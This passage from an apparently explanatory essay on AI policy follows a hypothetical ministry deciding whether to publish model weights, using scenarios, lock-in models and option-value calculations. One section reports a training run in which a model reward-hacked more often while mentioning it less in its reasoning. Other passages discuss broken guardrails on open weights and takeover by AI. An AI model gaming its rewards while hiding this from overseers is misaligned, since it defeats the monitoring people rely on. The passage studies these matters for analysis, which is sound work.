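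The ministry can take its endings from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether AI research becomes automated and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Three of the endings are enough to show how the step works.

In "Decentralised mayhem", a company publishes the weights of a powerful model with new guardrails meant to resist retraining. The guardrails hold at first, but by December 2027 a research collective has broken them without making the model any worse, and unrestricted copies are circulating. Automated attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and town governments, and nobody can recall the weights. Working backwards from the attacks, we can see that the towns would have needed better defences before the release, so publishing now closes the option of preparing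 them first. The table above lacks that entry because nobody had thought of town councils as a party to the decision. Waiting a year keeps the option open, but it helps the towns only if somebody spends the year strengthening their defences.

In "Silicon blackmail", a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. To avoid that, a government would need its own capable model and people who know how to run and improve it. None of the ministry's three courses closes that option by itself. Disbanding the team after the decision would close it, and a finance department might well propose doing so.

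In "A bright winter", progress stalls, and open models keep prices low and AI widely accessible. A policy of never publishing would leave the organisations that benefit in this ending dependent on whatever private companies chose to release.

Listing the options doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each ending is. The first and third endings come from a scenario in which AI progress levels off by late 2026. That did not happen, but strangers could break a published model's guardrails just as well in a world of rapid progress. If several endings require the same option, officials have reason to look at it closely, whichever ending they expect.

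Scenarios can also narrow what people consider. Popper describes how every American military service has to approve the official set of scenarios, after long negotiation. Once they agree, nobody wants to reopen the argument, so people stop considering any uncertainty the set leaves out, which works against the purpose of the exercise. This is a practitioner's account, not an experiment, but the mechanism is plausible, and the British government's five AI scenarios could become fixed in the same way. Requiring each round of work to add one ending that no department has approved would partly address this.

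Popper also draws on what the economist Herbert Simon called *uncertainty absorption*. Junior staff know which parts of their evidence are shaky, but the summaries they send upwards leave out those doubts. The list of closed options that reaches a minister is likely to be shorter and tidier than the one the analysts wrote. Staff can attach the original lists with little effort.

### Assumptions and imagined failures

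Every course depends on things staying true, and when one of them fails it can take options with it. The officials write these assumptions down for each course and ask what they would lose if each proved false. For the year-long service, an invented list might include:

- Open models need at least a year to catch up. If they need seven months, the ministry loses the chance to publish the model that others build on.
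- Nobody steals the weights. A thief who posts them online has in effect made the ministry's decision for it, and closed everything that publishing would close.
- The engineers stay. If they leave for better pay, the ministry still owns a model but may be unable to repair it.
- Researchers can learn what they need by sending requests to the ministry's servers. If they can't, the trial will end without the evidence that was the reason for holding it.

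Never publishing carries the same risk of theft, so it offers less control than its name suggests. The ministry can easily miss this risk because theft is not one of its choices. Popper warns that assumptions also get overlooked, because modellers state them openly at the start to make the calculation manageable, but after a while even insiders stop noticing them. So the list needs a date and a named official who will reread it.

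The officials then imagine that the plan has failed and write down why. In this exercise, sometimes called a premortem, they ask what did go wrong instead of whether something could. The exercise also gives people permission to voice doubts. Popper points out that a colleague who objects late, when a team under pressure is pleased with its work, risks anger and perhaps ostracism.

Suppose the officials imagine themselves a year from now, with the trial over and widely thought a failure. One writes that a rival published in the seventh month. Another writes that the trial never really ended. Other departments had built their own systems on the service, nobody had settled who would judge the results, and the ministry extended the trial twice, by three months each time. By the time somebody asked whether to publish or shut it down, shutting it down would have broken the benefits system, so the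 ministry was left with a permanent service that nobody had chosen.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, calls this *drift*, a term adapted from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People drift when they proceed by small decisions without recognising that they are committing themselves to a path that is hard to reverse. A table with one column for each official choice is badly suited to catching drift, because the loss comes from a series of extensions that nobody thought of as a choice. Imagining the failure is more likely to catch it, because the official has to explain step by step how the failure came about.

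### A second team, and what both teams missed

The Seagate executives did much better together than any of them did alone, which is the main argument for having a second team repeat the work. The second team should not see the first team's list until it has finished its own. It should also be part of the plan from the start, so that it can raise objections while there is still time to act on them.

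Comparing the two lists also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Suppose, for illustration, that team A lists 20 foreclosures, team B lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found 10 of the 20 that team A found, or half. If team B is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 entries are about half of everything there is to find, so the total is about 30. In general, if the lists have *a* and *b* entries with *m* in common, the estimate is

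N = a × b / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams saw 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different foreclosures, so about 5 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

With fish, the method assumes that catching a fish once does not affect its chance of being caught again, and that all the fish are about equally easy to catch. Foreclosures violate both assumptions. Some are obvious to everybody, and others can be spotted only with knowledge that neither team has.

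Suppose 8 of the 10 shared entries were so obvious that any team would have listed them, such as "we cannot recall the weights". Overlap on those entries is no evidence of how good the teams are at finding harder ones. Setting them aside leaves lists of 12 and 7 with 2 in common, which gives 12 × 7 / 2 = 42 harder foreclosures. Adding back the 8 obvious ones makes 50. The same two lists are therefore consistent with 25 unseen foreclosures instead of 5.

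There is some evidence that people's lists are uneven in this way. When Bond and colleagues sorted the business-school students' objectives into four categories, each student had covered one category well and nearly ignored another. On average, students named 2.6 objectives in their best category, where an even spread would have given 1.8, and 0.6 in their worst, where it would have given 1.4. If both teams come from the same ministry, they will probably neglect the same categories, and their lists will overlap because of these shared gaps rather than because the lists are nearly complete. Foreclosures that neither team could have thought of do not affect the calculation, because they change none of the three numbers.

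The estimate can also be too high. If team A consists of lawyers and team B of engineers, each will find things the other is unlikely to find, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. The estimate also depends on how strictly someone matches the entries. "Others can remove the safeguards" and "we cannot enforce our terms of use" might count as one foreclosure or two. With 12 matches instead of 10, the estimate falls to 25, and with 8 it rises to 37 or 38.

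Because the two teams came from the same building, it is safest to treat 30 as a minimum. The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to keep looking. If the teams had shared only 4 entries, the ministry would know that its search had barely started. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is complete, and the ministry may do better to respond by recruiting a third team as unlike the first two as possible. The ministry also cannot assume that the missing entries are minor, since the business students rated what they had missed almost as highly as what they had listed.

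### Adding entries with an AI model

An AI model can add another hundred entries to the list in a minute, so a ministry that has one has good reason to use it. The model can write entries from the perspective of absent parties, such as a town council in another country or a hospital's data protection officer. It can also search statutes and contracts for obligations that a choice would trigger, a task that people find tedious and do badly.

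The officials should still write their own lists first, because a hundred fluent answers from a model could narrow their thinking more than four sample answers narrowed the students'. A model is also a poor choice for the second team in the calculation above. It was trained on much of the same writing that the officials have read, so it would probably miss many of the same options. Two runs of the same model would miss nearly all the same options as each other, which would make the estimate from their overlap close to meaningless.

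Ji raises a different worry, that AI can make *radical uncertainty* look like ordinary uncertainty. Ordinary uncertainty concerns facts that better prediction could supply. Under radical uncertainty, the meaning and value of an outcome may change for the people who live through it, so no forecast can settle whether it is worth having. A score or a ranking can make such a future seem more settled than it is and make the alternatives it leaves out harder to see. Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly about personal decisions such as careers, though it extends to groups. Ji does not measure how often this happens.

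An official in the ministry might ask the model to rank the foreclosures by probability and get back a column of percentages, with "Towns lose the chance to prepare" at 4%. Somebody then deletes everything below 5% so that the list fits on a page. Nobody had any basis for the 4%, and the deletion removes the one entry that working backwards had added. People can make up percentages too, and Popper suggests that expressing the uncertainty in intelligence as probabilities might lose some of the doubts behind it, much as summaries do. A model makes this easier because it will put a number on anything and doesn't indicate when the number has no basis.

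Ji proposes that institutions keep durable records of the assumptions behind AI recommendations and keep alternatives visible until an irreversible commitment. The ministry could mark which entries came from the model and keep the entries the ministry discards, with the reason for each. It should also ask the model to explain how an option would be lost, instead of asking for a probability. The explanation should cover which party loses the option, what that party could have done with it, and which step of the plan takes it away. An official can check such an explanation by calling the town council.

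## Judging whether a closed option can be reopened

Some options on the ministry's list would be easy to get back after a mistake. Officials who fight to protect those would be acting like the players in Shin and Ariely's game, who kept using up clicks on doors they could have restored without penalty. So the officials grade each option by how hard it would be to reopen before anyone argues about which losses to accept.

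### Four questions and a grade

For each closed option, the officials ask:

1. What would reopening it cost, and could the party that wants it pay?
2. How long would it take, and would that be soon enough?
3. Whose consent would it need?
4. Will those people still want it when the time comes?

The worst answer determines an option's grade. An average would be misleading, because a cheap and quick reversal still can't happen if it needs the agreement of someone certain to refuse. Three grades are probably enough. An option is *easy* to reopen if the party could do it within its ordinary budget and powers, *hard* if someone would have to spend a great deal, wait for years or win over an opponent, and *lost* if nobody could reopen it in time for it to be useful. The entries below are illustrative.

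| Option, and what closed it | Cost | Time | Consent, and whether it is likely | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights (closed by a policy of never publishing) | Almost nothing | A week | A later minister; likely | Easy |
| End the service (closed by letting other departments come to rely on it) | £200 million | Two years | Those departments; unlikely | Hard |
| Run a national model team (closed by disbanding it) | £50 million | Four years | The finance department and new engineers; doubtful | Hard |
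| Withdraw the model (closed by publishing it) | No sum is enough | Never | Everyone with a copy; impossible | Lost |

The grade depends on how the officials word the option. "Publish the weights" is easy to reopen, but "publish the weights while researchers still have a use for them" may be lost within two years, so the wording should include why the party wanted the option. The grade also depends on whether the option can be reopened by the time it is needed. A four-year wait for a team is acceptable if the government needs it in ten years, but too long if the government needs it in two.

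Officials will be tempted to skip the fourth question because they cannot look up the answer. People adapt to a closure, so a hospital that has used a private supplier's model for five years may turn down the public model it once asked for. It may refuse because the private model is better, in which case the closure did little harm, or because it has lost the staff who could have run its own model.

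### Why reopening gets more expensive

Because of path dependence, an option that is easy to recover this year may be very hard to recover later. Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how this happens. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour.

After two draws the urn holds four balls. The chance that both draws were red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both were blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. All possible mixtures are equally likely at every later stage too. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so nobody can predict where.

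The first draw nevertheless has a large effect. If *r* of the *n* balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

The expected final share of red balls equals the current share. A red first draw raises it from 1/2 to 2/3 and a blue one lowers it to 1/3, a difference of 33 percentage points. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 50 of them red, a red draw makes the share 51/101 and a blue draw makes it 50/101, a difference of about one point. By then the final share has about a 95% chance of falling between 40% and 60%. This is lock-in because far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than at the start, although no single draw caused it.

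Now suppose somebody can buy blue balls to make the mixture even again. With two red balls and one blue, they need to buy one. With 200 red and 100 blue, the share of red is the same, but they need to buy 100.

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied a similar idea to markets. In the model that Arthur (1983) set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half prefer B. Both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. An R-type gets a payoff of a + r·n_A from technology A and b + r·n_B from B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each, r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds, and a is greater than b. R-types therefore abandon A when

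n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

Suppose that a is 10, b is 6 and r is 1, and that the other buyers' preferences are the mirror image. R-types then switch to B once it leads by five. Until one technology has that lead, the gap goes up or down by one with equal probability as each buyer chooses. It reaches five in one direction or the other after 25 buyers on average. From then on everyone chooses the leader, so the other technology never recovers.

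A government could pay R-types to choose A again, but the payment has to exceed B's lead minus four. That means paying each buyer a little over 1 when B leads by five, and over 46 when B leads by 50. This is why ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change the outcome, as Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Buyers who correctly anticipate one another's choices can make the lock-in worse.

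Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites, so a lead in that market tends to shrink. Officials grading an option can ask whether each new adopter makes the alternative more or less attractive to the next one. A published model that thousands of developers write tools for is closer to Arthur's case, in which adoption makes a technology more attractive, than to hydroelectric power.

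### How often people get stuck with something worse

Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Once everyone has settled on one side, small incentives to individual drivers will not change it. A government that can bind all drivers at once can still reopen the other option, though with difficulty. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967, four years after parliament approved the change and twelve years after 83% of voters rejected it in a referendum.

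Technological lock-in can last much longer when nobody coordinates a change. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) describes how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate nuclear power although they were thought inferior to other designs. The US Navy had invested early and heavily in developing light-water reactors for its submarines, which gave the technology a head start when a civilian market appeared. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Pressurised-water reactors, a kind of light-water reactor, are now also the most common type under construction.

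The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that bad lock-in is common. They accept that early events can have lasting effects, but they separate cases where people could have known better from those where people regret a choice only after learning more. They argue that only the first kind is a failure somebody could have fixed, and they find few convincing examples of it.

The best-known case that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute is the QWERTY keyboard. An account by IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's working paper, presents QWERTY as inefficient and VHS as technologically worse than its rival, Beta. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that August Dvorak, who designed the main alternative keyboard, was involved in the tests that favoured it, and that a government trial in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. VHS tapes could record for longer than Beta tapes,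 which many buyers wanted.

They also argue that if a technology is better by more than the cost of switching, its owner can profit by offering early buyers a discount and recovering the money later. Arthur's model rules this out because it assumes nobody owns the technologies or can set their price.

The dispute is hard to settle in cases like the reactors. Nobody developed the rival designs as intensively as light-water reactors, so nobody knows how good they would have become.

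Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger case on keyboards and videotapes. Their economic argument is weaker for some options on the ministry's list, because it assumes that someone can profit from reopening them. No company would earn much, for example, by giving towns a second chance to prepare for automated attacks. The ministry also has reason to care about mistakes that people recognise only with hindsight, since it is trying to stay able to act on what it learns later.

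### How AI decisions close options

Copying is the quickest way to lose an option for good. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the ministry's weights, and each would delete them on request with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them delete their copies is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and one remaining copy is enough to make a thousand more. Money and time do not help, because every holder has to agree. The loss may matter less over time, though, because few people will care whether the ministry can withdraw an old model if much better ones are freely available.

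*Dependence* makes an option gradually harder to reopen, as in the urn. Each department that builds on the ministry's service adds another system that somebody would have to replace and another group that will argue against replacing it. Staff who remember how to work without the service retire or move on. After ten years, their successors may not see ending the service as an option.

*Sunk investment* can close an option even if everyone is rational. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the ministry can build secure servers for £100 million or a support centre for users of published weights for £60 million, and that each would cost £10 million a year to run. Before it builds anything, the ministry saves £40 million by choosing the support centre. After it has built the servers, switching costs an extra £60 million, so it has a financial reason to stay with them even if it ignores the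 money already spent.

With *law and precedent*, the main difficulty is again getting other people's consent. The ministry can withdraw its own guidance, but only parliament can repeal a statute, and changing a treaty usually takes the agreement of the other parties. An amendment to the US Constitution must be ratified by 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it. Precedents are less formal but can also be hard to undo. If the ministry publishes its first model without an independent safety test and nothing goes wrong, the next team will ask why it should have to wait for one.

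*Concentrated power* can make a closed option harder to reopen, even though it reduces the number of people whose consent is needed. If one company runs every important model, a government has only that company to persuade, but the company benefits from the present arrangement and has fewer competitors who might force it to change. Officials should give a poor grade to any option whose reopening depends on a powerful party giving up its own advantage.

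*Lost information* is harder to notice than the others. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

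The shortcuts are called *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

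Suppose the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 appeared in the reasoning and 11 did not. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which 80 appeared in the reasoning and 46 did not. A supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

A developer with a copy of the model from before the mistake can retrain it without the penalty, which is cheap for a small run but very expensive for a leading model. But it will do so only if it learns that information was lost. The remaining text doesn't show that anything is missing, so somebody has to compare that text with another run or with the solutions themselves. So for any loss of information, the officials should also write down which comparison would reveal it.

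Old models can be useful in the same way. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which people learned only after its release because the test for it did not exist yet. The ministry can cheaply store early versions of its model to keep the option of running future tests on them.

### Institutions that might last indefinitely

Most of these grades leave some chance that people will eventually agree to reopen an option. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to remove that chance. They think an institution run by AGI systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mainly argue that this is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

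The argument has three steps. First, the institution has to preserve its values without error. Digital storage makes this easy because data can be copied exactly and kept in many places, which is also why nobody can recall published weights. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001%. An institution could store an entire AI system this way, and unlike a written constitution, the system could answer questions about situations the institution's founders never imagined.

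Second, the institution has to keep acting on those values. AGI systems could do all the work that now depends on officials and soldiers, who have goals of their own. The systems might still drift from those values as they learned, so for difficult decisions the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it the necessary facts and follow its judgement. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret it.

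Third, the institution has to survive. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch any potential rival and keep copies in many places of everything it needed.

Finnveden and colleagues regard the first and third steps as solid. They are less sure of the second, because nobody has solved the alignment problem and they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could halt technological progress to avoid surprises.

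Toby Ord had defined lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues define it instead by how far the range of likely outcomes has narrowed, partly because people may be able to change something but never want to. The fourth question in the grading procedure covers this possibility. MacAskill adds that a ruler who can design the next generation, whether of AI systems or of people, can give it values that support the regime, so nobody would want to rebel and the ruler wouldn't need to suppress a rebellion.

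MacAskill also argues that rulers would not need all this technology at the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that the point of no return may come long before anyone can build a permanent institution. He expects all such mechanisms, together with extinction and AI takeover, to reduce the variance in the value of the long-run future by about a third this century.

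The doubling alone doesn't show that the leaders can keep power indefinitely. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they have only a 35% chance of keeping it for ten periods, however long the periods are. To last indefinitely, they must also keep reducing the risk. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. So the argument depends on whether each period of security makes the next one safer as well as longer.

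The economist Robin Hanson doubted several parts of this story when MacAskill presented an earlier version in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software does not age either, but people keep changing it, and it stops working well as everything around it changes. Hanson also argues that immortality does not let anyone take over the world, since we can easily imagine immortal beings competing with one another for ever. He thinks a takeover would require one AI system to leap far ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which he considers unlikely.

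The historical record appears to support Hanson. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquest. In reply, Finnveden and colleagues attribute the end of past regimes to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. They argue that a world government would have no foreign enemies, AGI systems would not die, an automated army would not join a coup, and there might eventually be no major technologies left to invent.

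Their own evidence suggests at least one of these causes is weaker than it looks. They cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators fall for other reasons, and immortality alone would not keep them in power, much as Hanson argues.

His examples of drifting values are less persuasive. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace the old ones, and none of them can restart its founders from a stored copy. The objection about takeover seems stronger to me, because the third step of the argument assumes an institution that already dominates. MacAskill offers some ways around this. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a permanent treaty between them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that no power could conquer another. Both seem possible, but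 each adds a condition that has to hold for a very long time.

Arthur's two kinds of market help clarify the disagreement. In one, technologies become less attractive as they spread, so a lead corrects itself and the market keeps fluctuating. In the other, they become more attractive as they spread, so the market fluctuates at first but stops once one technology wins. Someone watching only the early years could not tell the two markets apart. Similarly, centuries of political change are strong evidence that past rulers lacked the means to make their power permanent, but much weaker evidence that rulers with AGI would lack them. If the chance of entering a permanent state were even 0.1% a year, a society would have a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years.

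Google's training mistake is relevant here too, because to prevent drift, an institution must be able to tell whether its AI systems still have the intended goals. If training can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less informative, the second step is further off than the storage calculations suggest. This is only partly reassuring because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, if developers keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, misaligned systems could end up in control, and people would have lost their options anyway.

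None of the ministry's three courses would create a permanent institution. But the officials earlier imagined a trial that never ended because each extension gave more departments a reason to ask for the next, which is escape velocity on a small scale. The officials should therefore ask who will decide on each renewal and whether those people will have more influence by then. If the departments that use the service will effectively decide, the officials should grade ending it as hard from the first day, even though ending it on that day would be easy.

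## Calculating what an open option is worth

The officials have graded the option to withdraw a published model as lost, so publishing would be permanent. It could still be the right choice. They now have to weigh the benefits publishing would bring this year against the advantage of choosing a year later, when they may know more.

Economists have worked out how to value an open option in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and irreversibly developing it. Conventional cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this rule approves irreversible projects too readily, because it leaves out what a decision-maker could learn by waiting. Claude Henry published a similar argument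 the same year. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of being able to use later information because the choice is still open.

### One year of learning

Suppose the ministry's model will be either harmless or harmful once strangers can alter it, and officials give it a 0.7 probability of being harmless. Any harm takes a year to appear. The payoffs, like all the numbers in the ministry example, are invented. They measure the net benefit over two years to everyone affected, including hospitals and researchers, and a benefit next year counts as much as one now.

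Publishing yields 10 in the first year. In the second year it yields 10 if the model is harmless and −15 if it is harmful, so the expected total is 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 12.5. The controlled service yields 6 a year, or 12 over the two years. If the ministry had to choose permanently at the start, it would publish.

It could also run the service for a year, find out whether the model is harmless, and then choose. If the model is harmless, it would publish it and get 10; if harmful, it would keep serving it and get 6. The expected total is 6 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 14.8, so waiting is now the best choice.

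| Course | Total if harmless | Total if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −5 | 12.5 |
| Serve for both years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Serve for a year, then publish without having learned anything | 16 | −9 | 8.5 |
| Serve for a year, learn the truth, then choose | 16 | 12 | 14.8 |

To isolate the value of learning, let P and S be the second-year payoffs from publishing and from serving, and let E stand for an expected value. A ministry that will learn the truth can pick the better payoff in each case, so it expects E[max(P, S)] = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. A ministry that will learn nothing has to pick whichever course is better on average, which gives max(E[P], E[S]) = max(2.5, 6) = 6. The quasi-option value is the difference:

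E[max(P, S)] − max(E[P], E[S]) = 8.8 − 6 = 2.8.

It can never be negative, because a ministry that learns something can always ignore it and do no worse.

Under the decision rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), the ministry should publish now only if the advantage of publishing over never publishing is larger than the quasi-option value plus the gain from being able to publish late even if it learned nothing. That gain is zero here because, having learned nothing, the ministry would go on serving. The advantage of publishing is 12.5 − 12 = 0.5, which is less than the quasi-option value of 2.8, so the ministry should wait.

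The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, names three conditions for this kind of result: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Dropping any one of them makes publishing now the best choice again:

- If the officials were sure the model was harmless, publishing now would yield 20 and waiting only 16.
- If they could recall every copy after a year, publishing now would yield 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 18.8, since they could publish, see what happened and go back to the service if necessary.
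- If the year of service taught them nothing, waiting would be worth 12 and publishing 12.5.

### How high to set the bar

Companies have the same problem with a factory they cannot resell. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) compares the chance to build one with a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through one of the book's examples, in which a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

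Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600, so a company with no later chance to build would build now. A company that can wait a year, and build only if the price has risen, can expect 0.5 × (300/0.1 − 1,600/1.1), or about 773. It should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

In most markets prices go on fluctuating, and no single date settles the matter. For that case Dixit and Pindyck derive an investment threshold. If a project costs I, the company should invest only once the project's value reaches

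V* = I × β/(β − 1),

where β is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − ρ = 0. Here σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, μ is its expected growth rate, and ρ is the discount rate. With ρ at 4% and no expected growth, a σ of 10% gives a threshold of 1.4 times the cost. A σ of 20% raises it to twice the cost, and 40% to 3.7 times. The usual rule sets the threshold at 1 whatever the uncertainty.

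The ministry's equivalent is the probability of harmlessness, p, above which it should publish. Publishing now is worth 25p − 5 and never publishing is worth 12, so a ministry that had to decide once would publish if p were above 68%. Waiting and learning is worth 12 + 4p, which raises the threshold to 81%. This can settle some disagreements. If one official thinks the model is 60% likely to be harmless and another thinks 80%, they would vote differently if the ministry had to decide once, but both should vote to wait if it can.

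The literature uses similar names for two different numbers. Traeger's quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which is 2.8. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the best the ministry can do when it is free to wait minus the best it can do when it must decide now or never, which is 14.8 − 12.5 = 2.3. The OECD calls this second number quasi-option value. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two were equivalent. Mensink and Requate's *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* identified the flaw in his proof, and Fisher later conceded.

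The difference can affect the decision. Suppose p is 90%. The quasi-option value is 2.1, because a ministry that waited would still benefit from learning. But publishing now yields 17.5 and waiting yields only 15.6, so waiting adds nothing and Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero. An official who concluded from the 2.1 that the ministry should wait would be wrong.

The ministry's choice is also all or nothing. When people can choose how much to invest, expecting to learn more later does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less in one year for more in another.

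### What the year has to teach

Suppose the year of service reveals the truth only with probability r, and that otherwise the officials remain as uncertain as before and keep the service running. Waiting is then worth 12 + 2.8r, which beats publishing when r exceeds 0.5/2.8, or about 0.18.

The ministry can use the same formula to work out how much to spend on research. If the service alone would give an r of 0.1, waiting is worth 12.28 and the ministry should publish now. A programme of tests that raised r to 0.6 would make waiting worth 13.68, so the ministry would come out ahead if it spent less than 1.18 on the tests.

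A bar of 18% looks easy to clear, but I think it flatters waiting. It assumes that the officials sometimes get proof that the model is harmless, whereas most evidence of safety is an absence of bad news. Suppose instead that a harmful model raises an alarm during the year with probability d, and a harmless one never does. After a quiet year the model might be harmless, or it might be harmful in a way nobody has noticed. If the ministry publishes after a quiet year, waiting is worth

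6 + 0.3d × 6 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3(1 − d) × 15 = 8.5 + 6.3d.

This exceeds 12.5 only if d is greater than about 0.63. With these payoffs, a trial that would catch half of all harmful models would therefore not justify the wait. The officials should agree on which kind of evidence they expect before they argue about how much they will get.

Spending on protection can also change the answer. If towns and companies had defences that cut the harm from −15 to −7, publishing now would be worth 10 + 7 − 2.1 = 14.9, slightly more than waiting, even with perfect learning. The defences would have to exist already, and the towns in the earlier scenario did not have them.

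### What waiting can cost

In the calculation so far, publishing late is as good as publishing early for the year that remains. A rival might change that by releasing a model that everybody builds on. Suppose this happens with probability q and cuts the value of publishing a harmless model late from 10 to 6. Publishing is then no better than the service, so the ministry gains nothing from learning whether the model is harmless. Waiting is worth 14.8 − 2.8q, which is more than 12.5 unless q is above about 82%.

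With both complications and the first kind of evidence, waiting is worth 12 + 2.8r(1 − q). If r and q are both 0.5, waiting is worth 12.7, and the ministry should wait. If r is 0.4 and q is 0.6, waiting is worth 12.45, and the ministry should publish. The pace of open models therefore matters more when the trial is weak. If open models' time horizons grow tenfold a year, an equal model arrives in about seven months in the earlier example, so the officials should set q fairly high. It need not be close to 1, because developers may not adopt the rival's model even if it is as good.

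With these payoffs, waiting is worth at least 12 whatever r and q are. Compared with the better choice, the ministry can lose at most 0.5 by waiting and 2.3 by publishing, so minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum loss, favours waiting. But the minimum of 12 assumes that the service keeps its value. If a popular rival also cut the service's second-year benefit from 6 to 3, waiting would be worth 14.8 − 3.7q, and the ministry should publish if q were above 62%. The −15 is also too severe if people can download something equivalent elsewhere, because holding back then prevents less harm.

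Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. In the OECD's example, delaying climate policy avoids irrecoverable spending but lets irreversible warming continue. A government faces the same problem if it delays releasing a defensive tool while attackers improve their own tools. The calculation still works if it subtracts this damage from the value of waiting.

The size of quasi-option values in practice is uncertain, and the OECD found few estimates. In one, for Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much to count benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality in an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. For companies, *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*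 found that Canadian copper mines expanded at about the times and on the scale that the theory implies. Mine owners can look up the price of copper, but the ministry has no market price for harm, so its −15 is a judgement. The calculation also gives an exact figure even if a possible outcome was never listed.

### Whether people learn without using the technology

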